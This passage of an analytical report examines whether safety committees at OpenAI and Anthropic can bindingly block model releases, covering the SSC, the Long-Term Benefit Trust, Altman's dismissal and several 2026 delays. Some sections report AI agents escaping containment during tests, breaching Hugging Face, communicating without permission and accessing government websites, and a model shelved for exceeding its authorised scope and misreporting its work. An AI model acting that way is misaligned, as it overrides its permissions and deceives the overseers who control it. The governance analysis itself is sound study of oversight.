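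A channel for reporting violations can bring a concealed problem to someone with the power to act, but a report does not by itself delay a launch. Employees can report a failure to pause as a violation only if the policy requires the pause, rather than leaving it to the company's discretion.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

At Microsoft, as at OpenAI, a negative recommendation takes effect only if the executives agree with it. At Meta, the same leadership team can demand more tests and approve the model, while OpenAI divides these roles between its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and Leadership.

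At Google DeepMind, someone has to judge whether a later version of a model has changed enough to need a new risk assessment. OpenAI gives the final judgement on unclear cases to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so at least the decision isn't left to a team that wants to avoid a review.

### OpenAI's rules and the six conditions

OpenAI's two frameworks apply to many of the same models, but they differ in how far they meet the six conditions for a binding approval. In the table, the committee is SAG, and "not stated" means the framework has no rule on the point.

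| Condition | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| The release falls within scope | Largely met for three kinds of severe harm; SAG settles unclear cases | Lower threshold of harm and more kinds of risk; covers internal use only in some cases |
| The default is to wait | Not met; Leadership can decide without SAG | Unacceptable risk prevents deployment, but the effect of silence from SAG is not stated |
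| The committee gets complete information in time | Partly met; SAG receives reports and can ask for more, but a minimum time for review is not stated | Tests take place before deployment; a deadline for informing SAG is not stated |
| Nobody can remove or punish members for refusing | Not met; Leadership appoints members for one year and decides on reappointment; protection against early removal is not stated | Not stated |
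| Overrides and waivers go on record and need a higher authority | Partly met; SAG's reasoning goes on record, but a duty to record Leadership's reasons for rejecting it is not stated | OpenAI must document why a risk is acceptable; a separate record of overrides is not stated |
| Going ahead without approval has a consequence | Corrective action for violations; a consequence for rejecting SAG's advice is not stated | A remediation plan for breaches of the EU code; a consequence for rejecting SAG's advice is not stated |

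## Can a board or a trust overrule the chief executive?

A company's directors can normally overrule its chief executive because they appoint him and can dismiss him. OpenAI's directors can therefore stop a release that the chief executive has approved against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. But this power can be very hard to use, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned as chief executive within a week.

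### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The directors of the nonprofit that then controlled OpenAI's business had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. They dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. They apparently acted partly for safety reasons, according to EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, in which legal scholars summarize their own paper.

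Neither the staff nor the investors had a vote on Altman's dismissal, but about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor. Many of them held valuable equity, and the dismissal seemed likely to ruin a company worth more than $80 billion. Microsoft and several venture capital firms also pressed for Altman's return. Five days after his dismissal, he was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned.

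The directors had legal control of the company, but much of its value lay in people who could resign. If the 700 had left, the board would have controlled an organisation of about 70 people, and those who left could have continued similar work at Microsoft, where the board had no say. So even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give in.

Refusing to release one model is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive. The company would lose some revenue and time, but employees would keep their leader and most of the value of their shares, so fewer of them would threaten to leave. Directors whose only real power is dismissal may do nothing about a dangerous release because the remedy is so drastic, which is a good reason to give them a separate power to block releases.

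### How OpenAI's board committee gained its powers

OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Two of its safety leaders had quit earlier that month. One of them, Jan Leike, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged the criticism and said the company had a lot more to do.

Altman was one of the four directors who led the new committee, alongside Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the head of security. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to review decisions he was responsible for as chief executive, with technical advice from people who worked for him.

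In September 2024 OpenAI turned the SSC into an independent committee of the board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and Altman left the committee. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Company leaders would brief them on the safety tests of every major model. The SSC would also oversee launches "along with the full board", with the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. That wording left unclear whether the four members could delay a release if the other directors wanted to go ahead.

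The SSC gained firmer backing when OpenAI reorganised in 2025. The company wanted to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and did not object after OpenAI agreed to conditions. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new company, and the SSC remained a committee of the foundation's board.

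### What the October 2025 memorandum gives the committee

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI confirms that the SSC can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if a model meets the company's risk thresholds. The SSC could therefore hold Heron back even though its flaw is too small to count as severe under the Preparedness Framework. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's concerns ranged from weapons to the effects of chatbots on mental health.

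The memorandum also requires a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. An approval right can be stronger than a power to halt, because a release has to wait until the committee approves it. But the right must be "consistent with current practice" as it stood before the reorganisation. Kolter described the committee's power as an ability to request delays, and said the agreements largely confirmed the authority it already had.

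Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the reorganisation, found in September that OpenAI had not published the contract or explained which actions count as relating to safety and security. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Heron would have to wait if the SSC said nothing.

On safety and security, both the SSC and the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh the financial interests of shareholders. A director who voted to release Heron because the company needed the revenue would break this rule. The director could still vote for release if they judged that the risk was small, or that people would benefit from having Heron sooner.

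The chair of the SSC, Kolter, has the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He also receives all the information the company's directors regularly get, and anything else they receive about safety and security. But if managers don't send the directors a worrying test result, the clause does not entitle him to see it.

The rules on resources are more generous. The company must give the foundation the staff, research, models and tools it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. In principle, the foundation could ask for a team of engineers to test Heron for the SSC. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The SSC's members are part-time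 directors, so without such staff they depend heavily on the employees whose work they review.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that he overlooked the foundation's duty of oversight. But Taylor was answering a question about staff for safety research, so his answer does not show how much help the SSC gets.

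The memorandum does not prohibit removing the SSC's members or replacing Kolter as chair. The foundation must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the clause does not require the attorney general's consent. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum on its own. A scholar whose paper EIN Presswire carried told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement, should its structure make it hard to sell shares to the public.

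Kolter has given the best evidence that the SSC uses its power. In November 2025 he declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever halted a release. Six months later he testified in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. He added that there had been no pushback.

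Kolter's testimony shows that the committee can change a launch date, and that a request for evidence may be enough to do so. It does not show how the committee would fare in a serious conflict, since he did not name the models or explain why the committee wanted them delayed. Managers may have accepted the delays because they respected the committee's authority or because the delays did little harm to their plans.

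### Two boards with almost the same members

The foundation can also act through the company's board, whose directors it appoints and can remove. If Altman ignored the SSC, the foundation could replace them with directors willing to dismiss him. But most of the foundation directors who would make that decision also sit on the company's board.

Until September 2026 Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also serve on the company's board. On 9 September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second. OpenAI had promised both attorneys general that it would have a second such director within a year, and the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company, calls this the bare minimum. (California's text refers to "at least one current NFP director", which could mean someone already on the nonprofit's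 board in 2025. Delaware's version of this condition does not contain the word "current", and even the campaign accepts that Christiano meets the requirement.)

Nine of the foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, still serve on both boards. If the foundation decides by a simple majority of all its directors, the other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need votes from four of those nine to remove anyone. The nine would be judging a board they sit on.

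Legally, the overlap matters less for safety than for other subjects, because directors must put the mission first on both boards. The practical effect may be larger, because the same people spend part of their time on revenue, customers and a future sale of shares, and must then disregard all of it when they discuss whether a model is safe. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on their duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer provides together with outside lawyers.

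David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both of OpenAI's boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain warns that this may create conflicts of interest, but it does not report a decision in which either man put his own company first.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has given an outside trust the power to elect members of its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent group of five people with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that under the original design the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three. According to Anthropic, the trust's appointees became a majority in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of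 the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

Anthropic published the details in its registration statement, which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. NDTV Profit and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describe the company's five classes of shares as follows.

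| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share; together 49.9% of the vote on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | No vote on general matters, except where the law requires one | Yes |
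| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The trust's single Class T share lets the trustees replace most of the board, but NDTV Profit notes that they cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They also do not run the company from day to day. To stop Heron, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with people who would order Amodei to wait. They would also have to hear about the problem well before the launch. The trust is therefore better suited to a long disagreement over the company's direction than to a dispute over one release.

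Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee. When KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* described the filing, the committee's members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic's directors are legally required to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public mission. They may therefore count revenue lost through a delay as a reason to release, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions.

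### Who can overrule the trust

In the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, as *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out. The scholars in EIN Presswire call this a "kill switch", because such a majority could end the trust and remove the directors the trust had appointed.

The new share classes affect who could use that switch. Founder LLC has 50.1 percent of the general vote, and a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If a vote on the trust follows the same rule, even all the public investors together can't change it without the founders. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and the employees can together overrule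 the trust.

On this reading, the people the trust is meant to check can remove that check. Amodei cannot do so alone, because he has only one of the seven votes in Founder LLC and needs the support of three other founders, as well as the employees. But the founders have worked together for years, and in a dispute over a launch they may well agree with one another more than with the trustees.

Google's parent company Alphabet owns nearly 10 percent of Anthropic, and Amazon owns close to 11 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Their shares after the listing are non-voting, so they have little formal say over the trust. They have more influence as suppliers. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, including $111 billion to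 Google and $110 billion to Amazon. Anthropic cannot cancel most of these agreements. If the directors held back an important model, the company would still have to pay its cloud bills while revenue fell, which would put pressure on the directors.

The founders' Class F share will eventually expire, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have left.

After the crisis at OpenAI, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he said it could not. His answer is harder to defend now that the trust has chosen a majority of the directors, who could in principle dismiss Amodei. But if thezvi's reading is right, the founders and employees could then use their votes against the trust, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign because they had no such votes.

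### Do such guardians do too little or too much?

Many critics expect bodies like the SSC and the LTBT to do too little. Their members gain nothing personally by refusing a release, while founders, investors and employees with shares press them to approve it.

OpenAI's record supports this criticism only in part. The SSC has delayed models, so it does more than approve whatever managers propose. But the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 followed failures to contain OpenAI's agents, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about those failures. OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee the investigation, which is useful but came too late to prevent the attack.

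In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust did not prevent this. The trustees may have thought the change was right, so this is weak evidence that they were timid, but it does show that having the trust did not guarantee the commitment. The trust's most visible work is choosing directors, and thezvi thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

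The scholars in EIN Presswire accept that guardians may do too little, but argue that guardians can also do too much and harm both investors and their own cause. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's "social mission". In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

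Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their investments in Unilever. The company lost billions of dollars in market value, and its chief executive resigned. The directors' attempt to end the Israeli licensee's sales of the ice cream helped make them permanent, because Unilever overrode the directors in 2022 and gave the licensee what it needed to continue.

The scholars see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, Altman returned, and several researchers with a reputation for caring about safety later left to start rival companies. OpenAI may have ended up less safe. The scholars think the 2025 reorganisation did little to reduce this danger, because the foundation still appoints the company's directors and can block its actions on safety grounds. They consider Anthropic less exposed, since its trustees know shareholders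 can remove them.

The argument rests on very few cases. The scholars count only three companies with guardians who could override investors, and two of those companies had a crisis. No one can know how safe OpenAI would have been if the board had left Altman in place. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors' plan failed because Unilever found a way to override them, so they may have had too little power rather than too much.

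One crisis began with a public break with the parent company and the other with the dismissal of a popular chief executive. The SSC's requests for delay were much smaller steps, and according to Kolter they met no resistance. A guardian with a narrow power over releases can therefore act without putting the whole company at risk, though two requests are too few to show what would happen if a delay cost billions of dollars.

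Anthropic's kill switch makes trustees less likely to act recklessly, but it can also make careful trustees too timid. Suppose the trustees believe Heron should wait, but the founders and employees strongly disagree. If the trustees expect to lose their powers by insisting, they may let the launch go ahead and save their influence for a more important dispute. If they reason this way each time, the trust will never hold back a release that the founders and employees badly want.

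## What happened when a safety review stood in the way of a release?

Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had twice formally requested a delay, but he did not describe either dispute. More is publicly known about an older body, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), through which OpenAI and Microsoft jointly reviewed OpenAI's models before deployment in 2022 and 2023. According to allegations in press accounts and court testimony, Altman misreported what the DSB had decided, Microsoft went ahead without it, and a model nearly skipped its review. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back several models over safety concerns, but it is much less clear that a committee played any part in those decisions.

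How much a committee mattered in each case depends on who made the decision, what they knew, and what would have happened without the committee.

### Three enhancements to GPT-4

In the winter of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Sam Altman told the company's directors that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the DSB had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

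If the account is right, the directors wrongly believed that two enhancements had passed a safety review. They ranked above Altman and could have told him to wait, but they had no reason to ask about features that a safety committee had apparently cleared. They might have been better off if they had been told nothing, because a director might then have asked whether the review was complete.

It is unclear from the account whether the DSB had refused the other two enhancements or had not finished reviewing them, whether OpenAI released them anyway, and whether Altman misled the directors deliberately or by mistake. The account is therefore evidence that the directors had bad information, but not that anyone overrode the DSB.

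### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. An independent OpenAI director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting. Altman had attended the meeting but not mentioned the test.

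Microsoft apparently made the decision, although it was one of the two companies behind the DSB. The test went ahead just as it would have without the DSB. A rule requiring approval works only if whoever has the model is willing to wait for it, or if someone else can keep the model from them. Microsoft evidently already had a working copy of GPT-4. OpenAI's directors could have objected, but they found out too late.

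Neither Windows Central nor *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes any penalty for Microsoft. Altman's silence about the test, however, was one of the reasons the directors came to distrust him before they dismissed him in November 2023.

Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified in 2026 that the board had also "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". She was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) notes that she now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so her account needs some caution. But it matches the other accounts in that the directors had authority over launches they heard about late or not at all.

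### The model that supposedly needed no review

Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the episode, described the best-supported of the DSB cases in a recorded deposition that the court played on 6 May 2026. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth. "No," she replied, according to a report by The Verge that techyes (2026) reproduces.

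Murati checked Altman's claim with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and sent the model through the review.

Windows Central describes a screenshot, purportedly from Murati's Slack messages, in which Altman indicated that the legal team had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the DSB's review. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, is probably the model in Murati's testimony. Windows Central adds that OpenAI's lead counsel "refuted the allegations". This could mean that the lawyer contradicted Altman's statement about the legal advice or denied the whole story. The first reading fits Murati's testimony better.

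On Murati's account, Altman was in effect reporting a waiver from the lawyers, not claiming to have granted one himself. The lawyers might have had a legitimate reason to grant it, for example if the DSB's rules covered only new models and they regarded GPT-4 Turbo as an update. But if the lawyers had not granted the waiver, nobody had, and this came to light only because Murati asked Kwon.

Murati made the key decision with better information than Altman had given her. If she had believed him, the model would probably have skipped the DSB. She was senior enough to question the chief executive and could go directly to the company's top lawyer. An engineer with the same message might well have believed it, or might have hesitated to check.

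Her testimony shows that the DSB reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, but not that the review changed the model. It also does not show what Altman would have done if the DSB had refused, so the episode does not establish whether the DSB's approval was binding.

### How far to trust these accounts

Murati's testimony carries the most weight because she gave it under oath about a conversation she took part in. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, points out that she risked a perjury charge if she lied. Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, so she has a competing interest.

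On the other hand, Murati does not seem to have been trying to destroy Altman. She testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully. She also called her criticism "completely management related". This makes her a more credible witness, but it suggests that she saw the episode as poor leadership rather than a plan to release something dangerous. The Verge's reporter, Field, was less impressed by her evidence as a whole, and writes in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026) that Murati's documents "mostly confuse her own story".

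Murati could also testify only to what Altman and Kwon had told her, so she could not know whether Altman had invented the legal advice or misunderstood a conversation with a lawyer. She was asked for her own understanding and did not claim more than that.

The evidence for the other two episodes is weaker. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* draws on accounts that insiders gave Hagey and someone else then summarised. Windows Central relays a report from the newspaper Hagey works for. Both probably rest on the same reporting, so they should not count as independent confirmations of the India test.

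OpenAI staff, including co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, also compiled memos about Altman. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), The New Yorker described them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei now runs Anthropic, which makes him Altman's rival as well as a former colleague.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Windows Central and Harrison Dupré report no reply from Altman about the DSB, though the first includes his reply to an accusation about an investment fund, which he said had not benefited him. OpenAI responded to the lawsuit in general by saying that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor of his own company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That is a reasonable point about Musk's motives,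 but Murati's account of her conversation with Altman does not depend on why Musk sued.

### What the jury decided

The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled anyone about the DSB, because the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Musk had accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose by becoming a for-profit company, and sought $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for OpenAI's charitable arm. The jurors deliberated for less than two hours, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

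OpenAI won only because the legal deadline for suing had passed. The jurors did not have to decide whether the company had broken its promises, let alone whether Altman had told Murati the truth, so the verdict does not clear him on that point or confirm what she said.

### OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026

By August 2026, the DSB was no longer the body in question. OpenAI had its own Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the SSC, and it was developing a model called Astra. Early that month, the company told Axios that it was pausing some work because of how capable Astra might be at cyberattacks. On 18 August it gave more details, which appear in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*:

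- It had paused reinforcement learning aimed at preparing models for deployment for two weeks.
- It was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.
- It had stopped a significant number of research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity until they met a tougher security standard.

OpenAI had concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework calls for a halt at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so the pause was not purely voluntary. But OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework.

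Axios attributes the pause to the company and names no committee that demanded it. SAG may have recommended it, or the SSC may have insisted on it in private. Managers also had good reason to choose it without being asked, because another of the company's unreleased models had just broken into Hugging Face's systems, and a second attack could have been disastrous for OpenAI as well as its victims.

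The pause was short. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and began to release Astra to selected customers on 3 September. The work resumed under stricter controls, so the delay may have made Astra safer. But nobody outside the company knows who asked for the pause, so outsiders can't tell whether management was free to end it at any time.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

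Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. An agent that gives up at every obstacle is of little use, but one that never gives up may get round an obstacle that is there for a reason. Suppose a customer asks Heron to repair a database, but Heron lacks permission to open one of the files. A lazy model would stop at once, while one that exceeds its authority might look for someone else's password and carry on. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, which would have made it more attractive to customers.

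This is the clearest known case of OpenAI giving up a planned launch for safety reasons. The company knew about the problem before any customer had the model, and it did not treat the improvement in persistence as a sufficient excuse. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns voiced by OpenAI's own researchers, so staff advice seems to have had an effect.

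Advice from researchers is different from a refusal by a committee, and neither CBS News nor KTVU mentions a recommendation from SAG or an order from the SSC. Jain runs a department, and it is unclear from the statement whether she had the power to stop the release or was explaining a decision by someone above her.

The written thresholds may not have required the delay either. A tendency to exceed instructions is not one of the three capabilities that the Preparedness Framework tracks, although it makes a model with those capabilities more dangerous. The SSC would have had clearer grounds to act, because the agreement with California allows it to halt a release even if the model meets the company's thresholds.

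OpenAI also had reasons of its own to wait. A few days earlier, it had disclosed that its models had accessed the websites of two US government agencies, and its executives were about to meet President Trump. Releasing a model that overstepped its authority would have been embarrassing at best. The company already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it had less to lose by shelving an upgrade than by shelving its only advanced product. Managers might well have reached the same decision without a committee.

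### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic first had models of its Mythos class in February 2026, according to Amodei. In April it gave access to a small group of cyber-defence partners, but it did not release the models generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports this from a post in which Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer.

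The restriction was a staged release that let defenders use the models before the public could. This order makes sense for a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, because defenders get time to repair the weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with the same tool.

Amodei said that by waiting, Anthropic had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He had an incentive to emphasise the loss because he was defending his record against a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, but the claim is plausible. By October, Anthropic itself said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, was nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If a rival can catch up within months, four months without general sales is a serious loss.

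In Amodei's account of the decision, as Constantin reports it, Anthropic acts as a single body. The account doesn't mention anyone who wanted to release Mythos sooner, or a committee that prevented it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't obviously explain the decision either, because Anthropic dropped the policy's commitment to pause in the same month that it first had the models. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders were willing to make a sacrifice, but not that anyone could have forced them to.

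### The delays Anthropic announced in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced further delays in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay describes three separate measures, which press reports sometimes conflate. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says the six-week delay applies to a model's public release, but WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* makes clear that it applies to the pretraining of the next model.

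| What Anthropic delayed | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers, which detect attempts to misuse a model, fell short of the standard Anthropic wants for more capable models |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Not stated | Anthropic wanted more testing and stronger monitoring and controls |
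| Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment |

The restriction on internal deployment is unusual because a company's own staff are normally the first to use a new model. It shows that Anthropic did not think holding back the public launch was enough. The delay to pretraining comes at an earlier stage of development, before there is a model to review.

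Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay to pretraining. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also did much more than it needed to for good publicity alone. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, and was moving more than 100 others. It had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur).

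Smaller-scale research continued during the delays, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had updated its top models in recent months. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. A single day's price can move for many reasons, but the rise gives no sign that shareholders were pressing for an immediate launch, so the leadership did not have to resist them, at least in public.

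By Amodei's account, Anthropic itself chose these delays. He calls the measures "voluntary and unilateral" and says the company hopes to formalise them over time. Johnson, Lotz and WPXI report no refusal by the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the board's safety and risk committee, though either body may have pressed for the delays in private.

He also wants the law to go further than Anthropic has. The company is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build more capable ones. For a much more capable model, he proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. He argues that voluntary commitments are not enough, and that regulators should be able to block both commercial releases and internal use. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi highlights Amodei's remark that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete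 solution".

### Why a voluntary delay does not show binding power

Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". A delay looks the same from outside whether the developers chose it or were required to accept it. It is evidence of a committee's power only if the people in charge wanted to release the model and could not.

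In the earlier example, the managers and the committee all wanted to delay Heron if the risk of harm was above 25 percent. In that case, the company would have delayed Heron whether or not its committee had any power.

A delay is still weak evidence that a committee's approval binds if an outsider does not know what the managers wanted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's risk is above the committee's limit of 5 percent and that the outsider thinks there is an even chance that the approval binds. Suppose also that managers would delay on their own only if the risk were above 25 percent, which is true of 60 percent of models over the committee's limit. A company with a binding committee always waits, while a company with an advisory committee waits 60 percent of the time. Seeing the company wait raises the outsider's estimate of the chance that the approval binds from 50 percent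 to 62.5 percent (0.5 divided by 0.8). If the outsider then learns that the managers wanted the delay themselves, the estimate falls back to 50 percent. A launch against the committee's objection would be much stronger evidence, because it would show that the approval did not bind.

For most of the 2026 delays, the company said its own leaders thought waiting was right. Taken at face value, these explanations make the delays stronger evidence of the leaders' good judgement than of a committee's power. But the explanations may be incomplete. A company that gave way to its committee might prefer to present the delay as its own choice, and managers might delay a model because they expect the committee to refuse approval. Thezvi makes a related point about Anthropic, which in his view sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not do the right thing, and sometimes is forced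 to act in ways that are not obvious.

The difference matters in practice when circumstances change. Before his November announcement, Amodei warned in the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. Executives who have chosen to wait still face those incentives, which grow stronger if a rival launches first or revenue disappoints. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay to pretraining if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. If a committee had to approve the start of training, the company would also have to satisfy people other than the executives who want the model built.

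## How does a review lose force while its rule stays in place?

A safety review can lose its force in at least six ways without anyone changing the rule that created it. Each removes one or more of the six conditions for a binding approval. A company may do this deliberately, but haste, mistakes and ordinary reorganisations can have the same effect.

### The risk arises outside the review

A committee can only refuse what it is asked to approve, so a review with too narrow a scope fails the first condition. A company can narrow the scope by exempting a model, as Altman allegedly claimed OpenAI's lawyers had done for GPT-4 Turbo. A model can also pose a danger before it reaches the committee.

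The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 happened during internal cybersecurity tests, before anyone had to decide on a release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. Even a committee's absolute veto over launches would not have applied. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires some safeguards before large-scale internal deployment, but it is unclear whether a test counts as deployment, and OpenAI does not mention any committee that had to approve these tests.

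OpenAI's technical safeguards had a similar gap. The company did not run the tests with the classifiers and automated reviewers that protected its customers. It monitored the models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. OpenAI later found that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

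OpenAI reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. That is a weaker reason for leaving out monitoring, because staff can watch a test without changing how hard it is for the model.

Staff also missed chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents were communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the communication was. Their teams fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

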